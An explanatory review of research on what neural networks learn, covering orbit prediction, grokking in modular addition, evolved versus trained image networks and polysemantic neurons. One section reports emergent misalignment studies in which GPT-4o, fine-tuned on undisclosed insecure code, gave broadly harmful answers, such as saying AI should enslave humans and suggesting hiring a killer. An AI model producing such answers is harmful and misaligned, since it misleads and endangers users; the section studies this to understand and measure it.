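People now often adapt one trained model to many new tasks, so it matters whether the model has learned something that carries over. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) investigates this using planetary motion. Kepler could predict orbits accurately by treating them as ellipses, but Newton's law of gravity also explained them and applied to many other problems. Under that law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them.

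The researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planet positions. It predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 would mean perfect predictions. They then fine-tuned it (trained it further on a smaller dataset) to output the force on a planet instead of its next position, but it did so poorly. When they searched for the formula that best matched the model's outputs, five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, three of which didn't include distance. The force data were sufficient to find Newton's law, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered it from the same data every time.

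Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that such models instead learn just enough about the board to tell which moves are legal. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks to predict the next move, and the networks' top predictions were almost always legal. When the researchers fine-tuned one network to reconstruct the board, it often got the position wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This makes sense given the training task, because a network can predict legal moves without distinguishing between positions that have the same ones.

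Still, a model can reuse much of what it learned from predicting moves, even if it doesn't represent the board exactly. A transformer first trained to predict moves and then fine-tuned to judge which colour had more pieces on the board was right 95.6 percent of the time, compared with 75.4 percent for one that started from random weights.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models trained to reason at length: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces, and asked it to predict the remaining values. The masses are constant within a solar system, so the inverse-square rule would have been enough to predict them. Most of the predictions were poor, even though Newton's law was certainly in the models' training data. The test covered only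 five solar systems, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the original failure to how the data was presented by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random starting representation. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring bins were close together in space. It never fully learned this, and when Liu and colleagues examined the trained model, a circular orbit appeared as four fuzzy clouds.

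The researchers then supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new networks predicted orbits well, but their internal representations depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, the researchers could read off the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, they could read off the force better than the dimensions, and the R² for the force rose to about 0.999.

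Newton's laws explain why two positions are enough. Over a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model given two positions can get the first part of the sum from them, but it has to work out the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A model given 100 positions can instead fit a curve to them and extend it. Curve fitting gave the lower prediction error because it was less sensitive to noise. Choosing the model with the best predictions would therefore have meant choosing the one that had not learned the force law.

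Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. They conclude that researchers need to build explanatory structure into training because they can't count on extracting it afterwards. Liu and colleagues' work supports this, but it also shows that a transformer can learn to represent the force under the right conditions, which came from people who already knew the physics. Liu and colleagues only speculate that their force-based model would do better on truly unfamiliar motion. Also, being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it.

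### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Fine-tuning can also generalise much further than intended. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect the researchers call emergent misalignment. These answers included a claim that AI should enslave humans and a suggestion that a user who was unhappy with her husband hire a killer. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model.

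Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind the answers matters, not just their content. This resembles the two-cue problem. The fine-tuning examples fit both a model that writes insecure code only when a user asks for code and a model that is malicious in general, because they include no harmless conversations that would distinguish the two.

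Gradient descent seems more likely to produce general misalignment than narrow misalignment. Soligo et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, trained a narrowly misaligned model, but only by adding a term to the loss that penalises changes in the model's output probabilities. They found that the general solution had a lower loss and was less sensitive to disturbances. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to reach other solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong runs that were better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Changing the schedule therefore did little to prevent this failure, although changing the random seed could alter how an image classifier failed.

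Researchers still disagree about why the general solution is so easy to reach. One explanation is that the model has already learned to imitate malicious characters, and fine-tuning simply strengthens this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports experimental support for this explanation. It identifies a small set of directions in the activations that existed before fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of harmful data. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 percent of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises such explanations for depending too much on subjectively chosen manipulations of a model's internals. It instead examines whether the generalisation is surprising given which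 data the original model already represents as similar.

The size of the effect is also hard to measure. Many studies use at most about fifty questions, some fewer than ten, and have another language model judge the answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the results change with the questions, the judge and the cut-off score, and that a model that has only become less capable can look misaligned. Their benchmark has 3,202 items covering eight kinds of behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They exclude questions from the fine-tuning domain and compare almost every model with a control trained on the same prompts but with good answers.

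Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets. The controls showed almost no misalignment, so the misalignment in the other models came from the harmful answers in their training data, not from the test questions or fine-tuning itself. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could behave very differently. Each combination of model and dataset was trained only once, so we can't tell how much of this variation would appear between repeated runs.

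Greater capability doesn't seem to protect a model from misalignment. Betley and colleagues found almost no misalignment in weaker models but a rate of about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4o. A stronger model may more readily learn what the insecure answers have in common. They also found that harmful answers were more common when a question's format resembled the training data, for example when the model had to format its reply as Python code. A test with ordinary questions could therefore miss misalignment that appears when the model is writing software.

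### Does broader training data leave less outside?

According to *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025), developers usually deal with unfamiliar inputs by training on so much data that a model is unlikely to encounter anything new. On this view, a model may not need to generalise far beyond its training distribution if that distribution covers nearly everything people ask of it.

The strategy can work without covering every case. Thirty cues with two values each can occur in more than a billion combinations, but 30 well-chosen examples are enough to determine all 30 weights of a linear model. This may be why a few randomly placed coins made such a difference in CoinRun. But large networks aren't linear, and the effect of one cue can depend on many others, so they may need far more examples.

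Conklin doubts that more data can fully solve the problem, because no dataset can contain every possible sentence and several different rules will always fit the ones it does contain. He cites language models that did much worse when familiar words appeared in new contexts, or when sentences were longer than those in training, even after training on more language than a person hears in 200 lifetimes. Most of the studies he cites for this date from 2018 to 2021, so they are weak evidence of current models' error rates. Geirhos and colleagues similarly argued in 2020 that large datasets still contain systematic biases. If nearly all photographs of cows show grass, collecting ten times as many the same way won't separate the two cues.

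Testing how far a commercial model generalises is difficult because outsiders usually can't inspect its training data to check whether a task is new to it. Open problems in mathematics avoid part of this difficulty, since no training set can contain a solution that nobody has found. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) describes FunSearch, a system in which a language model writes short programs and a separate program scores their output. One of its tasks was the cap set problem of finding the largest set of points in a grid, with three values per coordinate, such that no three lie on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, while the largest known before had 496. Later AI systems have also proved statements that mathematicians had left open. These results are evidence that such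 models can do more than repeat or slightly alter answers in their training data.

This is strong generalisation, though perhaps not to a different kind of input. The models had presumably trained on a lot of mathematics, and a new solution can combine known methods in a way nobody has tried. Success on one open problem doesn't imply success on the next. FunSearch generated a very large number of programs and kept only those that scored well, which works in mathematics because a computer can check each candidate. A hospital that uses a network to read X-rays needs nearly every answer to be right, and it usually has no comparable way to check them.

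## Do small networks learn tidy solutions or disorganised ones?

Liu and colleagues could check whether their orbit models represented force because they already knew the formula. Researchers have gone further with a few small networks trained on simple tasks, working out most of the computation, and their findings depend heavily on the task. Networks trained to add numbers around a clock face often learn a compact algorithm based on trigonometry. Networks trained to draw a single picture have learned disorganised internal patterns, although another network draws the same picture using orderly ones.

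### Grokking

Addition modulo P gives the remainder after dividing a + b by P. Clocks do this with P = 12, so five hours after 10 o'clock is 3 o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible input pairs. The network soon got all the training pairs right but still failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 training steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent.

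Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Power and colleagues first described it in 2022. The network had almost no training error left by the time of the jump, so something other than training error must have favoured the new solution.

### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm from the trained weights. The network first turns each number into a point on a circle. At frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113, and the network represents a by the cosine and sine of that angle. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns, so the network needs no separate step to wrap around.

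The network then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the last layer can compute the score as a weighted sum. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

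One frequency would be enough if the arithmetic were exact, but some wrong answers would score almost as high as the correct one. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores only about 1.4, because the five waves all peak together only at the correct answer.

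Regular patterns in the weights don't prove that the network relies on them, so Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether it uses the algorithm. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70 percent. When they replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values calculated from trigonometric formulas, the loss rose by only 3 percent and the accuracy stayed the same. When they removed the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines, the network did worse than if it had treated all answers as equally likely.

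The formulas can replace the parts of the network they describe, which is unusually strong evidence that the explanation is faithful. But the analysis took a lot of manual work, and the network was tiny and performed only one task.

### Why the network stops memorising

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they could look for them earlier in training. They measured how well the network did using only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised the training pairs. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, the loss on unseen pairs hardly changed, but the network's answers on the training pairs depended more and more on the five frequencies. The sudden improvement on unseen pairs came afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers.

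Grokking was therefore a gradual process with a sudden effect on accuracy. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when accuracy would jump.

Training also included weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In linear models, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data even without weight decay, but here it was added deliberately. The trigonometric circuit works with smaller weights than memorisation does, so once the circuit was in place, weight decay gradually removed the memorised solution.

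*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a theory by Varma and colleagues in which the two solutions compete in this way. The theory correctly predicted two further effects. In ungrokking, a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it continues training on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed jump leads to only partial success on new examples. Both make sense if memorising becomes less efficient as the number of examples grows, while the general solution stays equally efficient.

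Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, got a different result for division modulo 97. All eight of their networks trained without weight decay eventually generalised, but the median run took 1,255,000 steps, compared with 98,000 with weight decay. Their networks trained on random batches, whereas Nanda and colleagues used all the training data at every step, so noise from the batches may have helped the networks generalise. Weight decay seems to speed up grokking a great deal without always being necessary.

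### Different algorithms for the same sum

Even when one network learns a tidy algorithm, others trained on the same task may learn a different one. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many similar transformers to add modulo 59. Some used the algorithm above, called the Clock in the paper, and others used a new one, called the Pizza.

The Pizza algorithm also places the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 7 and 9 all add up to 4, and all three midpoints lie on the line through 2 and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The midpoint is

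cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The bracket gives the midpoint's direction, which depends on the sum of the inputs. The factor in front gives its distance from the centre, which depends on the difference between them. This factor is zero when the inputs are opposite each other on the clock, so the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, even though the sums are different.

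With an odd modulus such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. The networks compensated by using several circles, on which different pairs are nearly opposite. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8 percent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 percent when they kept three. When they isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's output scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

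Which algorithm a network learned depended on details unrelated to addition. The Clock multiplies the inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that controls how much information each position takes from the others. The Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues gradually replaced the learned attention with constant attention, the networks switched from the Clock to the Pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. Networks on both sides of the transition answered every test sum correctly.

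Most of the networks that learned the task did not qualify as either. Only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers, and 6 to 12 percent of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in circles. The others had lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. Their criterion was strict, requiring at least a 99.5 percent match to perfect waves, so many of the rest may still have been fairly regular. But we can't assume that a network has a tidy algorithm just because it has grokked.

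The answer also depends on how much detail we include. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders under several divisors. In both kinds of network, each group of neurons narrows down the answer in a different way, and the groups' combined scores identify it. That description may be enough for someone who wants to know how these networks add, but predicting which sums fail when part of the network is damaged requires knowing about the opposite pairs.

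Circular representations also appear in a very different kind of network, the diffusion model, which generates an image by starting with random noise and removing it. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used pictures of the letters A to W to represent the numbers 0 to 22. Given pictures of W and C, for example, the model had to draw a B, because 22 + 2 = 1 modulo 23.

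The model grokked this task after training on 90 percent of the pairs. In the version with one fixed picture per letter, its activations contained waves at four main frequencies, which the model multiplied as the trigonometric identities require. When each letter had 256 handwritten versions, the model worked out the sum in the early stages of removing noise and improved the picture in the later ones. Kim and colleagues leave open whether similar mechanisms appear in tasks other than modular addition. *Assign and Add* (2026) found similar waves in a model trained on a composite arithmetic task, and one neuron's responses almost perfectly matched the theoretical pattern.

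Researchers are still working out why training produces these waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies how they emerge from random weights in two-layer networks. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that such analyses assume part of what they need to explain, because they describe the weights as waves from the start. It instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

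### Two networks that draw the same skull

Modular addition has a short exact solution that mathematicians knew beforehand. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, suspect that networks usually turn out much less orderly. According to their fractured entangled representation hypothesis, training a network for a fixed objective tends to split a single concept into disconnected pieces that do the same job in different contexts (fracture) and to mix up things that should be independent (entanglement). In an entangled image generator, for example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which Kumar and colleagues compare to clean, modular software.

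Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from its own small network, which took a pixel's x and y coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Users looked at 15 pictures and picked the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then made the next generation by randomly changing the weights of the chosen networks and occasionally adding neurons or connections. Users had no fixed target, so someone who began with an egg could end up with a teapot.

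Such a network is unusually easy to inspect. Its only inputs are pixel positions, so the activations of any neuron across all inputs also form a picture, which shows everything the neuron does.

Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull at 256 × 256 pixels. The new skull looked identical to the original.

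The pictures inside the two networks were very different. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and remained throughout. Separate neurons corresponded to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The network had only 24 distinct patterns, because many of its neurons just passed an earlier pattern on to the next layer. The trained copy had far more patterns, many with fine, irregular detail that looked little like a skull. Symmetry appeared only in its output, not in any of its 12 hidden layers.

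Kumar and colleagues also varied individual weights to see how the drawing changed. In the evolved network, one weight controlled the height of the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained copy, changing a weight distorted the skull in ways that had no clear meaning. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, while weights in the trained copy that changed the apple's size also altered the stem. The researchers chose the published examples to show both networks at their best, but the full set of variations is available online.

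*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) gives a more general account that fits the two skulls. Two representations can be equivalent on all the observed data and still behave differently when someone intervenes on them.

Kumar and colleagues think the difference matters when a network has to learn or create something new. If almost every small change to the weights ruins the skull, further training has few useful changes to find. But varying one weight at a time is only indirect evidence for this, because gradient descent changes all the weights together, in a direction chosen to reduce the error. It might find useful changes that these tests miss.

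### How far the comparison can be trusted

The trained network's patterns look disorganised when viewed neuron by neuron, and a simple rotation of the activations is unlikely to reveal hidden order. Kumar and colleagues tried principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. The patterns became slightly more organised but remained far messier than those in the evolved network. The researchers also changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. These changes still altered the evolved network's skull in meaningful ways but distorted the trained copy's. A more complicated transformation could still reveal order.

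Another possible explanation is the unusual activation functions in these networks, which include sines and Gaussians. A Gaussian such as exp(−x²) has the same value at x and −x, so a single neuron can make a pattern symmetrical. But the trained copy had the same functions and did not use them this way. Kumar and colleagues also trained standard networks with only ReLU neurons, and these were disorganised inside too. Their neurons showed recognisable skulls covered in irregular detail that cancelled out in the final image.

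A more serious limitation is that each network learned only one picture. Kumar and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the picture shows the network's whole behaviour, and they treat it as a rough analogy for everything a language model can do. But the task also removes the main reason to learn a general rule, because every pixel was in the training data and the network never had to predict an unseen one. The loss measured only the error in the colours, whereas the addition networks that grokked usually had weight decay, which penalised separate solutions for separate cases. Without a similar penalty, it is not very surprising that a network learned the left and right sides of a skull separately. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on several skulls to see whether it then learns that skulls are symmetrical.

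Human choice also makes the comparison uneven. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out that people curated the process that produced the Picbreeder images, which limits what we can learn from them about other images. Users probably preferred networks whose offspring changed in interesting ways, and in those networks a small change to the weights leaves the picture intact.

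Kumar and colleagues largely agree, and this history is central to their explanation. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between about the 20th and 36th generation, long before they looked like a skull, and later generations inherited the symmetry. Gradient descent fitted its network to the finished picture from the start. They claim only that Picbreeder shows an orderly solution exists, not that it is a better way to train networks.

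They also don't claim that gradient descent must always produce disorder. They suggest that a version that sought novelty instead of a fixed target might avoid the problem, and that other methods can produce disorder too. In a 2011 experiment, Woolley and Stanley used NEAT to evolve networks to match fixed Picbreeder images, without people guiding the selection. The resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target may matter more than the training method, although a large network is not necessarily disorganised.

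### Attempts to produce orderly networks

Do and colleagues tested whether the evolved wiring produced the order. They kept the weights of 0 and 1 that define the wiring of a Picbreeder network, randomised the others, and trained the network by gradient descent. Some of the new internal patterns were symmetrical, but the effect was fragile and the network never became as orderly as the original. The details of the set-up seem to matter. When Kumar and colleagues trained the original evolved architecture without first converting it into layers, all three attempts got stuck before reproducing the skull.

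Do and colleagues then took an ordinary trained network and repeatedly removed neurons whose patterns closely resembled another neuron's in the same layer, retraining after each round. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its remaining patterns were clearer and more symmetrical. Standard pruning methods did not have this effect even when they left the same number of weights. The best number of layers also differed from picture to picture.

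To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used a vision-language model to check whether the image still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that could be changed without losing the subject. Networks pruned by standard methods scored zero on all three Picbreeder images, while networks pruned by the new method always scored above zero. They admit that the measure is imperfect. It rewards robustness to small changes, and a network could be robust without having separate parts for the eyes and mouth. They also applied their method to other images and again found symmetrical patterns and meaningful changes, so the effect isn't limited to pictures that people bred.

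Sheppard and colleagues changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress the first network's activations into a few numbers and reconstruct them. The first network had to do its task while keeping the reconstruction error low, which pushed it to use patterns that are easy to compress. The second network learned mainly from the activations it already reconstructed well, so that it wouldn't adapt to the irregular ones.

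When they used ordinary gradient descent to train networks to draw the butterfly, they got the same irregular patterns as Kumar and colleagues. With the added pressure, the patterns in successful runs were more symmetrical, though the drawings lost some detail in the butterfly's body. Results varied with the random starting weights. Two of the four researchers, Lehman and Stanley, also worked on the original skull study, so this is not a fully independent replication.

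The same method sped up grokking. On division modulo 97, the median run with weight decay alone needed 98,000 steps to generalise. Adding the method reduced this to between 8,000 and 48,000, depending on the version. Without weight decay, three versions reduced the median from 1,255,000 steps to between 11,000 and 66,000. With the fourth, only one of eight runs generalised within the limit of four million steps. These figures don't include the extra computation needed for the second network.

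It is less clear that the speed-up comes from learning what orderly activations look like. In one control, the second network kept its random starting weights throughout. When it compressed one layer's response to one input at a time, the median run still needed only 33,000 to 41,000 steps to grok. Some of the benefit seems to come from forcing activations through a narrow channel. Faster grokking means that a network generalises sooner, but it doesn't show that people can follow the network's computation more easily.

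### Noise can choose the decomposition

These experiments deliberately changed the wiring or the loss. Ordinary SGD also arrives at one of several possible decompositions of the same function, and in one very simple case researchers can predict which one. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained networks to return their input unchanged. Each layer adds its own contribution to its input, so the obvious solution is to set all the weights to zero and let the input pass through.

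With one input and two layers, the output is u₂ × u₁ × x, where each u is 1 plus that layer's weight. Any pair with u₁u₂ = 1 computes the identity, just as any two weights with a product of 3 gave the same outputs in our earlier example. The researchers added random noise to the correct answers, so the training examples never agreed exactly. SGD quickly reached the curve of solutions, then drifted along it to either (1, 1), the obvious solution, or (−1, −1), where each layer flips the sign.

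All solutions on the curve have the same average loss, but the gradients from individual examples differ in size. With standard noise, their average squared length is

4 × (u₁² + u₂²)

This is 17 at (2, ½) and 8 at (1, 1) or (−1, −1), which is the lowest value on the curve. The size of the gradients matters because SGD takes steps of finite length based on random batches. To a good approximation, it therefore behaves as if it were minimising

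average loss + (step size / 4) × average squared length of the batch gradient

The second term is small, but on the curve it is the only one that varies.

In larger networks, the same formula often predicts a less obvious solution. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, any rotation or reflection in the first layer is equally good, as long as the second layer reverses it. In 16 runs with 16 inputs, Arditi and colleagues found first layers very close to this prediction. Adding weight decay brought them close to the obvious solution. If some directions are noisier than others, the first layer also stretches the input by different amounts in different directions. It stretches a direction with 16 times the noise variance twice as much, and weight decay reduces this difference without removing it. But when the researchers wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, which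 doesn't change the functions the network can compute, the weights shrank to zero even without weight decay.

The analysis covers only linear networks and doesn't prove that SGD must converge to these solutions. But it shows that a network's interior can depend on noise in the answers, even though that noise doesn't affect the function the network should learn. The result is predictable from an equation but may still look disorganised to someone inspecting individual neurons, since a rotation can mix all 16 inputs in each of them.

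This effect can't explain the disorganised skull. Kumar and colleagues trained on all the pixels at once, so there were no random batches. Their target also had no noise. Once a network matches every pixel exactly, every gradient is zero and the extra term no longer favours one solution over another.

### Will larger models be tidier?

Kumar and colleagues use the term "representational optimism" for the belief that good internal representations develop by themselves as models and datasets grow. They cite as an example the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as different models improve, they become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar, and that they may be converging on a shared statistical representation of the world.

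Even if this is true, agreement between models would not show that their computations are tidy. The Clock and the Pizza start from the same circles but use them differently. Two models could likewise represent the same inputs as similar while each uses several separate mechanisms for the same concept.

Evidence from the behaviour of large models is also hard to interpret. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, and it correctly answered 9 in all three trials. For 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 every time. They conclude that GPT-3 had separate procedures for adding different objects. Its successor, GPT-4, got both right. It may have learned a single procedure for addition, perhaps through something like grokking, or enough separate ones to cover both cases.

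In tests from 2025, GPT-4o could draw a man's hand with an extra thumb but not an ape's hand with one. The model may have learned two unconnected ways of drawing hands, or it may have had too few pictures of ape hands to learn from. Newer models have since replaced all those tested, and the tests used only a few responses to each prompt.

Kumar and colleagues expect disorganised representations to do the most damage at the frontiers of knowledge, where training data are scarce. AI systems have since solved open mathematical problems, which lie at such a frontier. This counts against a strong version of the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the systems' internal representations are organised. The trained skull network drew the skull perfectly even though its representation was disorganised, which Kumar and colleagues found only by examining its neurons and weights.

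## Can the neurons of large models be read directly?

Each neuron in the skull networks took only pixel positions as input, so a single picture could show everything it did. A neuron in a large model can receive more possible inputs than anyone could list, so researchers have to infer its role from a sample of the inputs that activate it strongly. For some neurons, the sample has an obvious theme, such as curves or mentions of Colorado. Others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that seem unrelated.

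The best-known polysemantic neuron belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and responds strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. We can't tell from its activity alone which of the two is in the picture. Early researchers could make sense of almost none of the neurons in the network's last layer, and much of the field concluded that single neurons were the wrong parts to study. In late 2026, researchers at two companies argued that this conclusion was a mistake, at least for modern networks.

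### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition. A network that needs more features than it has neurons can give each feature its own direction in activation space and let the directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in 2022 with a toy model:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists how strongly each feature is present. The table of weights W compresses this list into fewer numbers, and Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped, expands it again. Training adjusts W and the biases b to bring x′ as close to x as possible.

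Suppose a model has to store five features, each either 0 or 1, in only two numbers. One good arrangement points the features at the corners of a regular pentagon, so that neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and the others 144. If each direction has a squared length of 1.447, then the entries of WᵀW, which are the dot products between directions, are 1.447 for a feature with itself, 0.447 for neighbours and −1.171 for the other pairs. If every bias is −0.447 and only feature 1 is present, the five totals are 1, 0, −1.618, −1.618 and 0, and the ReLU turns the negative ones into zero. The output equals the input, so two numbers are enough for five features as long as they appear one at a time.

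When two features appear together, they interfere:

| Features present | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |

The neighbours come out 45 percent too strong. Features 1 and 3 disappear, and the output contains only feature 2, which was absent from the input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a popular account of the same kind of error, in which "dog" and "heart" together look like "apple". It also mentions a small network that Anthropic trained to remember 400 features with 30 neurons.

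Whether superposition is worth this drawback depends on how often features occur together. If each of the five features is present 1 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 2 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain more than one. A model that stored two features perfectly and ignored the rest would fail on about 60 percent of the inputs that contain any feature. But if each feature is present half the time, 81 percent of all inputs contain at least two, and the pentagon gets all of those wrong.

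The toy model also shows why superposition would make neurons hard to read. If feature 1 lies along the first axis, the first stored number rises with features 1, 2 and 5 and falls with 3 and 4, so a person studying only that number would see a polysemantic neuron. When the features are equally common, any assignment of features to corners works as well as any other, so we would learn nothing about two features from the fact that they share a neuron.

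*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a polysemantic neuron is not proof of superposition. In a layer with two neurons, one feature could point along (1, 1) and another along (1, −1). Both neurons would respond to both features, but the features would not interfere because their directions are at right angles.

### The cat and the car

Nick Cammarata, now a researcher at the AI start-up Goodfire, helped find the classic examples of polysemantic neurons when he worked at OpenAI. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and his colleagues had misread them.

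Early researchers relied heavily on synthetic images, which they made by adjusting an image's pixels, much as training adjusts weights, until the neuron's activation was as high as possible. The training photographs included so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the synthetic images even when the neuron detected something else, according to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report on the essay. Cammarata's team constrained the method so that the synthetic images activated the neuron more like real images do, and also looked for the inputs that suppress it most.

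They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. It also responds to flames and to the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, and round things such as balls and wheels suppress it. These extra cases matter because a researcher could always find, after the fact, some property that any two objects share, whereas a flame has little in common with a cat or a car apart from its outline.

The other classic example was a circuit from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and others, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. The researchers thought that the network was storing the car feature in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to read. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 高, the "dog" neurons respond to symmetrical objects that face the camera, and pass this information to both the car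 and dog circuits. Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of the kind *Zoom In* described.

Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture for making almost the whole last layer unreadable. Reinterpreting two examples doesn't explain a problem that widespread. Later image networks included changes that help deep layers learn. With improvements of this kind, and the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. When he retrains the original architecture, its deep layers are still messy. So the early researchers were right about what they saw in InceptionV1, and the disagreement is about the cause.

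Consistent with this, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, another old network, explanations of single neurons were less complete and less interpretable than explanations based on principal components. This is a good reason not to read AlexNet neuron by neuron, but it isn't evidence about later architectures.

If superposition were the cause, the mixing should get worse as a network runs short of neurons. Cammarata trained versions of his improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had a neuron for each kind.

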